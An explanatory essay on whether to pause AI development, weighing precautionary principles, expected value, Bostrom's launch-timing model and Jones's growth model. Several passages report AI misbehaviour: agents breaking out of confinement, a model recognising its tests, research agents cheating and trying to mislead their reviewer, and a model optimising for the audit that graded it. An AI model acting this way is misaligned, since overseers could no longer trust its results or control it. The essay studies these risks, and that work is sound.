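In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including the precaution, because precautions carry risks too. A regulator who delays a new medicine until it is proven safe may let people die who needed it. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein argues that people don't notice this problem because they look at one danger and overlook the others. The third state in the director's table likewise has a possible catastrophe on both sides.

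The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to save a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts from John Rawls, who thought maximin was reasonable only under special conditions. Gardiner would use it when all of these hold:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to discount the ones they have.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
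- The other options have outcomes that they can hardly accept.
- The threats are realistic, so that a wild story about a falling pencil doesn't count.

These conditions don't apply to Harsanyi's traveller, who knows roughly how rarely planes crash and cares a lot about the job. AI meets some of them better than others. Extinction is clearly unacceptable, and researchers have described realistic ways to lose control of a capable system. But a patient who hopes that AI will speed up a cure cares a lot about the difference between 20 and 100. And if a rival might cause the same disaster during a pause, pausing doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum.

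The condition about probabilities is a problem for people who use both kinds of argument. Arguing that experts put the risk at 10%, and that this is far too high, relies on a probability, while invoking Gardiner's version means giving the probabilities little weight. Either argument could support a pause, but the 10% can't also be evidence that we don't know how likely a catastrophe is.

Sunstein proposes that governments should take special precautions against a catastrophic worst case even if they can't reliably estimate how likely it is. They should also consider what the precautions cost, whether cheaper ones would work as well, and what new dangers they create. This principle is more workable than a blanket ban, but officials must still decide how to weigh these considerations.

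Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers Sunstein's objection more directly. A version of the principle needs a serious enough harm, sufficient evidence, and a precaution in response. Steel requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means both consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the standard of harm and evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the consistent precautions.

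A rule against anything that could conceivably lead to catastrophe would forbid the director from continuing and, because of the rival, from pausing too. That rule is inconsistent, so the director must demand better evidence. Suppose the new rule requires a known mechanism and some signs of it in real systems. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might be enough evidence about the agent. If nobody has similar evidence about a rival, the rule supports a pause. If the evidence about the rival is just as good, the director must look for a different precaution, such as a pause that the rival also joins, or stronger confinement while work continues. If a three-month outside review would remove as much risk as closing the project, the review is the more efficient precaution.

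Steel's version doesn't forbid everything, so Sunstein's objection fails against it. But that version requires a judgment about how much evidence is enough, and people who disagree about AI risk will probably disagree about that too.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

Expected value has a weakness of its own when a probability is tiny and the outcome is enormous. In Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger without a weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, he promises to come back the next day and use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal is almost certain this is a lie. But if he thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, handing over the wallet has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, so by expected value he should do it. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can promise more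 days.

Some critics think worry about AI works in the same way. Extinction is so bad, especially if we count all future generations, that even an absurdly small probability of it seems to outweigh everything else.

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that we should follow expected value even in such cases. A 99% chance of saving a billion lives is surely better than saving one life for certain. Lowering that chance by another 1% of its value, while again multiplying the lives by some huge number, gives a gamble that is better still. After about 1,375 such steps, the chance is one in a million. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last is better than saving one life for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at some step a slight drop in probability outweighs any number of extra lives, or that "better than" doesn't carry over from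 step to step.

Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), defends treating very small probabilities as zero. He argues that a person has only one life, and a gamble that pays off once in a quadrillion lives will almost certainly make that life worse. His cut-off is about one in two quadrillion. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set his at one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

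Any such cut-off seems arbitrary, and ignored risks can add up. If 10,000 laboratories each ran an independent 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, Buffon's rule would let each ignore its own risk, though there would be about a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe. A cut-off would have to apply to the laboratories' combined risk, and it isn't obvious which risks belong in the same group.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024) that a theory must be either reckless or timid if we keep the principle that whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure benefit for a minuscule chance of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes better to turn down a gain of any size to avoid a tiny extra risk. Both are hard to accept, and philosophers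 have not settled which is worse.

The director may not need them to. In reply to the comparison with Pascal, Bengio says that a 5% chance of extinction isn't tiny, and that the losses don't have to be infinite to be unacceptable. Most of the survey figures above are over 1%, and people routinely use ordinary decision-making for risks of that size. LeCun's figure of under 0.01% is below Buffon's cut-off, though it could still be far above Monton's.

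Narayanan and Kapoor would object that these percentages are no better founded than their forecast about aliens. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that the survey is worthless and the true risk is zero, but allows a 10% chance that its median is about right. The sceptic's own estimate is then 1%. The same arithmetic would make aliens a priority if we gave that forecast a 10% chance of being right, so the 10% needs support from outside the forecast. AI risk has at least a described mechanism, and agents have already broken out of confinement, while the alien forecast has no similar support.

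A decision might also make only a small difference to the total risk. If the risk is 5% and a particular measure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, it lowers the risk by 1 in 20,000. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected 400,000 lives saved. People routinely take precautions against much less likely harms, as when they fasten their seat belts on every trip.

The argument becomes Pascalian when someone claims a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk and makes it look important by multiplying it by all the people who might ever live. Neither side of the debate should rely on this reasoning, since it can also be used against a pause, which might have a one-in-a-trillion chance of depriving humanity of that future.

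### Acting early or waiting for proof

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, calls the practical problem an "evidence dilemma". AI abilities can improve quickly, while good evidence about their risks takes time to collect. If governments act early, their measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that waiting carries these risks, but they add that governments have to prioritise and can't act on every speculative danger.

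In the director's first table, an unnecessary pause is a loss of 30, and failing to pause when it was needed is a loss of 1,020. A director who uses expected value should therefore pause long before failure becomes more likely than not. This difference in losses is a reason to act on incomplete evidence, but only when people can easily reverse the measure. A law that makes every developer install a useless filter could last for decades and take effort away from something better.

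A government that insists on proof could wait a long time for evidence that a company already has. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on 5 November 2026 that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, so hardly anyone outside the company could judge how convincing the finding was.

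### Who has to prove what?

Bengio puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about, and Buhl and colleagues put it on the developer. There are good reasons to put it on the developer, who creates the risk, earns much of the profit and knows most about the system. Makers of new medicines already must show that their products are safe and effective before they can sell them.

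Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a government must be able to explain burdensome restrictions to the public. On this view, those who want a restriction must justify it with more than a guess about extinction, even if that guess is the median of many.

That is a sound demand to make of governments, but a similar one applies to developers. A company that runs a dangerous system exposes people to risk because it believes its safeguards will hold, and reasonable people can reject that belief too. The people exposed did not agree to the risk and can't opt out of it. States also don't wait for proof that a disaster is likely before restricting private people who endanger others. Nobody may store explosives in a flat, for example, even though most such stores would never blow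 up. But unlike the danger of explosives, the danger of a future AI system isn't well established.

The standard of proof matters at least as much as who bears the burden. Suppose the director thinks the safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, and no rival is involved. The laboratory continues if critics must show that failure is more likely than not, but it pauses if it must itself show that the chance of failure is below 2.9%. The choice between these standards decides the outcome for any estimate between 2.9% and 50%, a range that includes many published estimates of AI risk.

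In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, a majority of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Their tolerance is a value judgment, and they have no special authority over how much risk everyone else should accept.

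Developers could be required to produce the evidence, because they hold it, and governments could be required to show that a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Governments would then need a much weaker justification for a short pause to let outsiders inspect the laboratory's agent than for a permanent ban on the research.

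## What does waiting cost, and what does it buy?

A laboratory that pauses can resume next year, but one that launches a system nobody can recall can't undo the launch. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed this kind of difference in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, using the example of a wilderness that someone wants to develop before anyone knows how valuable it would be in its natural state. If the owners preserve the land, they can still build on it later, whereas they can't restore it if they build and then learn that it was precious. Preservation is therefore worth more than a simple sum of expected benefits implies, because it lets the owners act on what they learn.

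One benefit of waiting is option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD uses the narrower term quasi-option value for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. Delay has this value only if the outcome is uncertain and people have a chance to learn more about it.

### What research is worth before a launch

Suppose the director of the invented laboratory thinks a new system has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case launching it is worth 100, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case launching it is worth −1,000. A year of research before the decision costs 5. The expected values are:

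- launching now: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −10
- never launching: 0
- waiting, if research reveals the truth: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 85
- waiting, if research detects half the dangerous cases: 0.9 × 100 + 0.05 × (−1,000) − 5 = 35
- waiting, if the director learns nothing: 0 − 5 = −5

In the last case the launch is still not worth the risk after a year, so the director cancels it, having lost 5 by waiting. The delay is worthwhile only because of what the researchers might find, and it beats never launching as long as they detect more than 15% of the dangerous systems. False alarms reduce the benefit. If the research that detects half the dangerous systems also rejects a fifth of the safe ones, waiting is worth 17 instead of 35.

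The case for waiting also depends on the harm being irreversible. If the director could withdraw a dangerous system after losing only 20, launching now would be worth 88, slightly better than a year of perfect research. That is why it makes sense to release a new spelling checker and fix it later.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

The example puts the cost of waiting at 5, but some people would put it far higher. About 170,000 people die every day, and a delay is irreversible for anyone a more advanced AI would have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from these deaths. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky heart surgery, while critics have compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him without the operation. A better surgeon may be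 available next year, but the patient might die before then.

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. In his simplest model, humanity launches superintelligence today or never. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

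(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

1 − x > 0.029

x < 0.97

So people who cared only about their expected years of life should accept up to a 97% chance that everyone dies immediately.

Most of that tolerance comes from the 1,400 years. If a successful launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67%.

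The 97% limit comes from comparing launching today with never launching, a choice hardly anyone faces. If a few years of work could cut the risk from 50% to 10%, launching today would be foolish, even though 50% is well below the limit.

### How long to wait

Bostrom therefore accounts for time. In his timing model, safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year until the launch.

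Suppose the risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. Meanwhile 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the wait costs only 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly better. Once the risk has fallen to 20%, another year removes only 2 points, and the deaths during that year also cost about 2 points (2.5% × 80%). That is roughly the time to launch. Bostrom's formula gives the exact risk at which to stop waiting:

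p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. In this example, the model's best plan is to launch when p, the chance of killing everyone, is about 19%.

The same formula gives these waiting times, in years:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
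|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If research removes a thousandth of the risk each year, people die during the wait while the risk barely falls. If it removes 99%, almost all the risk is gone after a year. Long waits make sense only when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. But if launching means almost certain death and research doesn't reduce the risk, the best plan is never to launch. If the starting risk is 10%, the median in the survey of AI researchers, and research removes a tenth of it each year, it is best to launch immediately.

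These results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. A constant rate of 2.5% a year gives people 40 more years on average, but real death rates are low for the young and rise with age. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive. With 0.8% in the formula, the risk threshold for launching drops from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months. Bostrom's constant rate keeps the algebra simple, but it overstates deaths during the next few years of waiting by a factor of about three.

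### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing

Bostrom then changes his assumption about what people value. The case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year shows how much difference this makes.

If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, centuries of extra life lose most of their value, while dying soon remains almost as bad. The best wait then rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to zero, because waiting delays that better life as well as risking that people miss it. When the improvement is large enough, impatience favours an earlier launch.

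Most people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the average number of years is the same. Bostrom accounts for this by making each extra year of life worth somewhat less than the one before. With a typical figure for this decline from health economics, the best wait in this case goes back up to about a year.

Reasonable changes in preferences move the recommended wait between zero and 2.6 years. Bostrom is right that none of them justifies waiting decades in this case. But the adjustments all use the same high starting death rate, and the difference between no wait and 2.6 years would matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to launch next month.

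### Pausing with the system in hand

A more elaborate version of the model separates the years before anyone can build such a system from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use its help. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that. His "swift to harbor, slow to berth" policy is therefore to build the system quickly and pause before deploying it. The best pause usually lasts from a few months to a few years.

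This changes the argument from option value. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If researchers can learn what they need only from the finished system, waiting to build it teaches them little. But they still learn a lot from weaker systems, and nobody has measured the burst of rapid progress that Bostrom assumes. His plan also requires developers to hold a very dangerous system safely while they study it, and in 2026 two leading companies failed to hold much weaker ones.

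Bostrom also adds safety tests, which a system with risk r fails with probability r. For example, suppose a system is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% risk, for an average of 50%. If it passes one test, the average falls to 32%, and if it fails, the average rises to 68%. The best plan is then to launch after good results and keep working after bad ones, instead of setting a fixed date. In his simulations, the tests sometimes allow an earlier launch and sometimes make the launch safer. They would help less if the system recognised tests and behaved well for that reason, and not at all if the people in charge ignored the results.

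The best length for a pause also depends on events outside AI laboratories. If ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, fewer people would die during a pause, so a longer one would make sense. In one of Bostrom's examples, doctors can foresee a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years, and waiting 50 years then carries about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does today. Advocates of caution therefore have a good reason to fund research on ageing. If weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous during the pause, for example by helping people make biological weapons, the best pause would be shorter.

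### Whose interests, and whose consent?

The paper deliberately leaves out future generations and what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the statement about whose interests count doesn't excuse the paper. He calls it a kind of "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. Häggström holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the one that includes future people for later.

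Häggström also objects that the model replaces what people want with what would give them the most well-being. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people also care about humanity's future after their own death. Overriding these preferences on the grounds that people are confused about their own good is paternalistic, and he finds that unacceptable when the risk of killing everyone is 95%.

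Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even Häggström thinks may be too much. But he considers the consent of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition for the most momentous action in history.

Bostrom has answered similar criticism from other readers online. He wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. He accepted that caring about your children is a reason to want a later launch, but added that caring about your parents is a reason to want an earlier one. He also argued that governments act more as if they served their living citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who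 might ever live.

These are good reasons to do the calculation, but weaker reasons to present the surgery comparison as the right one without repeating whose interests it leaves out. The comparison also strengthens Häggström's point about consent. A surgeon has to ask the patient first, while a company that launched superintelligence would be deciding for 8 billion people, most of whom had never heard of the plan.

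People with different life expectancies would also disagree about when to launch. If a tenth of the risk is removed each year, then under the formula a person with five years left should accept a launch at a 65% risk, while a person with 60 years left should wait until the risk is down to 13%. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A long pause chosen by majority vote would be imposed on dying patients who never agreed to it, and an early launch would likewise be imposed on everyone else.

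### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion when he counted everyone who might ever live. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that each second of delay in settling the galaxies around us loses the potential for over ten trillion human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would forfeit all of them. If the future could last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years, or 1% of that time.

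In the 2026 timing model, when the risk is already small, one percentage point is worth about five months.

The two papers are compatible. The 2003 paper already contains a section on person-affecting views, which argues that someone who counts only existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people must still be alive when the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper develops that section with numbers. A person who gives some weight to both views will want a pause somewhere between the two answers, but first needs to decide how much the lives of people alive now count relative to lives that may never begin, and neither paper provides that weighting.

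### Richer lives and longer lives

The economist Charles Jones looks at a different benefit, that AI could make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), he assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. Jones says he made up the 1%.

To compare the two, he expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States it is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so the multiple is about 6. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and has a 1% chance of ending everyone's life. People should therefore keep using AI as long as

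0.01 × (value of a year of life) ≤ 0.10

that is, until the multiple reaches 10. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need of extra goods.

The multiple rises faster when extra consumption loses its value more quickly. If an extra dollar is worth half as much when consumption doubles, people have to become 55 times richer before the multiple reaches 10. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If the extra dollar is instead worth a quarter as much, they should stop using AI after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If AI carries a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, they should not use it at all under either assumption, since 0.02 × 6 is already more than 0.10.

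In a second model, the risk comes all at once, when people adopt AI. If extra wealth loses value at the faster rate as people get richer, they should accept at most a 4.9% risk in return for 10% growth. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because a person can get only so much out of wealth. But if AI gave 10% growth and also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit would be 29%, because longer life directly offsets a risk to life.

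The researchers' median of 10% lies between these limits. On Jones's figures, adopting AI at that risk would be a mistake if it only made people rich, but could be worthwhile if it also doubled their lifespans. In Bostrom's results, the very high limits also come from longer life.

Jones also finds that caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. When he gives future years more weight, the highest risk worth accepting for infinite wealth alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This seems to conflict with *Astronomical Waste*, but people in Jones's model must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it deprives all later generations of longer lives. If people could adopt it later at a lower risk, those generations could still live longer.

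Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until research can't lower the risk any further. Houlden's (2024) *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* extended Jones's model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, the code had sometimes missed the best answer, and a pause was worthwhile in some cases after all.

### What a year of waiting has to achieve

Bostrom's two papers are easier to compare if we ask both how far a one-year wait must lower the risk of extinction to be worth it. Take a starting risk of 10%:

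| Who counts, and what they gain | Cut in the risk needed to justify a year's wait |
|---|---|
| Existing people, whose life expectancy rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 2.2 percentage points |
| The same, but with today's actual death rate | 0.6 points |
| Existing people, whose life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years | 0.6 points |
| Everyone who might ever live, as in *Astronomical Waste* | about one ten-millionth of a point |

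If a year of safety research removes a tenth of the risk, it lowers a 10% risk by one percentage point. Someone who accepts the first row should then launch today, while someone who accepts any other row should wait. They could agree completely about how dangerous the system is and still disagree about whose lives count, which is an ethical question, and about a forecast for medicine.

They also need to know how much risk a year of waiting removes, and nobody has measured that. The amount surely depends on how people use the year. If companies spend it training stronger systems, the risk could go up. Safety work can also fall short, as OpenAI's repairs did in September.

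A laboratory could at least collect some evidence by hiding dangerous flaws in test versions of its system and counting how many more its researchers find with each extra month. In the director's example, a year of research had to catch only 15% of the dangerous cases to be worthwhile. If the researchers found almost none of the planted flaws, a year spent on the same methods would probably be wasted.

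## What is the case for continuing the research, and the case against?

A year of waiting lowers the risk only if the right research continues during it. "AI research" covers several kinds of work. Capability research enables systems to do more. Safety research makes a system less likely to do harm. Risk research, such as testing for dangerous abilities or investigating a break-in, shows what could go wrong. Doctors and scientists also use finished systems as tools, for example to search for new drugs.

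### Stopping one kind and funding another

A government could ban capability research and fund the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drafts a treaty along these lines. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Existing models would stay in use, so a biologist could still use one to look for antibiotics and a safety researcher could still study how it works. A company can also shift its own work from capabilities toward safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic, while delaying its next model, moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100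 other employees to follow.

The division doesn't hold when the same work serves two purposes. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, and also much easier to sell. A tester checking whether a model could help build a weapon has to find the best way to get that help from it, and the same method would be useful to anyone who wants the weapon.

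The treaty has this problem too, because it limits training by scale, whatever the purpose. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A hospital training a new diagnostic model at that scale would exceed the limit, even if the model were harmless. The treaty would also restrict research on better training algorithms, because they would let models under the limit keep getting stronger. That restriction could apply to a safety researcher who had found a more efficient way to train honest models.

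### Learning by building

One argument for continuing is that researchers need capable systems to test their safety methods on. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and now wants to slow down so that researchers can learn from them.

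So Amodei, at least, no longer thinks the argument favours moving quickly. It could also be repeated indefinitely, because researchers in 2030 could dismiss the models of 2026 as too primitive to learn from. A developer who uses it to justify building a stronger model should be able to name something important that researchers can't learn from current models.

Capable systems might also do the safety research themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the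 model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on three to five benchmarks. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. If a method closed none of the gap on one of the benchmarks, it scored zero overall.

Chen and colleagues kept a further benchmark hidden from the agents. On that benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

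The comparison is biased toward the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could revise a method after seeing its score, and their result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas.

In a separate trial, the somewhat weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its safety training. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to what companies hope for, that each model will help make its successor safe. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that measured its success, and the audit covered only the ten known behaviours.

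Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. Most of the cheats resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that chance would raise its score, and eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods reported as successes came from cheating. But the reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so it may have had the same blind spots, and the true rate of cheating is at least 2.4%.

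The whole study depended on having a benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the most important safety questions have no benchmark. Someone has to judge what a test on a weak model implies about a strong one, and how much ten studies prove when they all share an assumption. People are bad at such judgments, and an agent trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they don't notice. This could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent intended harm.

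In most sciences, later experiments expose mistaken conclusions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and physicists gave up the idea because of experiments and then relativity theory. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a superintelligent system is safe, they may discover the mistake only after releasing it. The errors could also accumulate. Suppose each model helps to certify the next, and each certification has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. The chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations is then about 40%.

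Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not extend to work that people can't easily check. For work that people can check, the study is good evidence that AI can speed up safety research. It is weaker evidence for building stronger systems, because the agents ran on an existing model and researchers could keep using them during a pause in capability research.

### If rivals don't stop

Even MIRI's researchers think a pause by the United States alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. An agreement between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

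Roger Dearnaley puts numbers on the argument from rivals in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post by StanislavKrym. He supposes an 80% chance of a good outcome if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a less careful rival does. If the careful company stops and the rival carries on, the chance falls by 20 percentage points.

That assumes that stopping has no influence on the rival. Let q be the chance that the rival stops too, and assume that all then goes well. The careful company should stop if

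q + (1 − q) × 0.6 > 0.8

that is, if q is above 50%. If the rival is only slightly less careful, with a 75% chance of success, q need only be above 20%. A company that thinks much better of itself than of its competitors will therefore find it easy to justify continuing.

Continuing the research also affects rivals. Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence, it leads others to race too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also hold back Chinese companies, partly because the American models available to them would be less capable.

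People who agree about the danger still disagree about whether to continue the research. The essayist Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling companies, employees and countries to stop regardless of what others do. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case as being that a global pause probably won't happen, and that the world will then depend on having safety-minded people inside the companies. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who helps to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who quit and raise the alarm do get results. Alexander's worry about losing safety-minded people is reasonable if they would have changed what their company did, but little is lost if they would only have made it look more responsible.

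### Stored-up computing power

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. If developers' stock of chips doubles every year, the first big training run after a three-year ban could use eight times as much computing power as the last one before it. Without the ban, training runs would have grown in smaller steps, and developers could have tested a model at each step. Better algorithms could also accumulate during the ban and add to the jump.

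This is a problem for a pause that blocks only the largest training runs. Such a pause may also gain little time; Lifland's group estimated only days for Anthropic's postponement. A broader pause would store up less potential for a jump. MIRI's treaty restricts research on algorithms, but it tracks new chips without ending their production, so the stock of chips could keep growing. To prevent the jump, governments would have to raise the training limit gradually at the end of the pause, and still be able to enforce it when everyone was impatient to use the chips.

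### Cures, growth and market forces

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warn against taking a slowdown lightly, because it could delay new cures and abundant robot labour. They still want the US government to prepare the means to slow down in case the risks of automated AI research prove serious.

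How much a pause would delay these benefits depends on how many of them need stronger systems. Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and a column in Semafor's *View* predicts that existing capabilities will drive years of innovation and growth as companies build more data centres. If that is right, doctors could use present systems to prevent many of the deaths that count against delay in Bostrom's timing model. But Bostrom's largest gains come from curing ageing, and nobody has shown that present systems can do that.

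Some industry leaders see no need to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects market forces and competition to push companies to make their models safe, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, has said they should "run as fast as they can". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes leaders who bristle at the suggestion that their companies can't ensure safety on their own.

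Market pressure discourages some failures, since a hospital will cancel its contract for a chatbot that recommends the wrong doses. It works less well when the harm falls on someone who never bought the product, as it did on Hugging Face in July 2026, and it can't correct a company after a catastrophe that nobody survives. Competition can also make companies less careful. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released its model Astra even though the people who tested it had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half of its tests.

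### No second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most uncompromising case for stopping in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding, humanity will die out.

Scher and colleagues summarize the reasoning. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers in a modern model until it performs well, and nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. Developers still can't reliably stop models from lying, gaming their tests or giving forbidden answers to people who trick them, although these should be much easier problems than controlling a system smarter than its makers. The harder problems will probably appear only when systems are so capable that people couldn't recover from a mistake.

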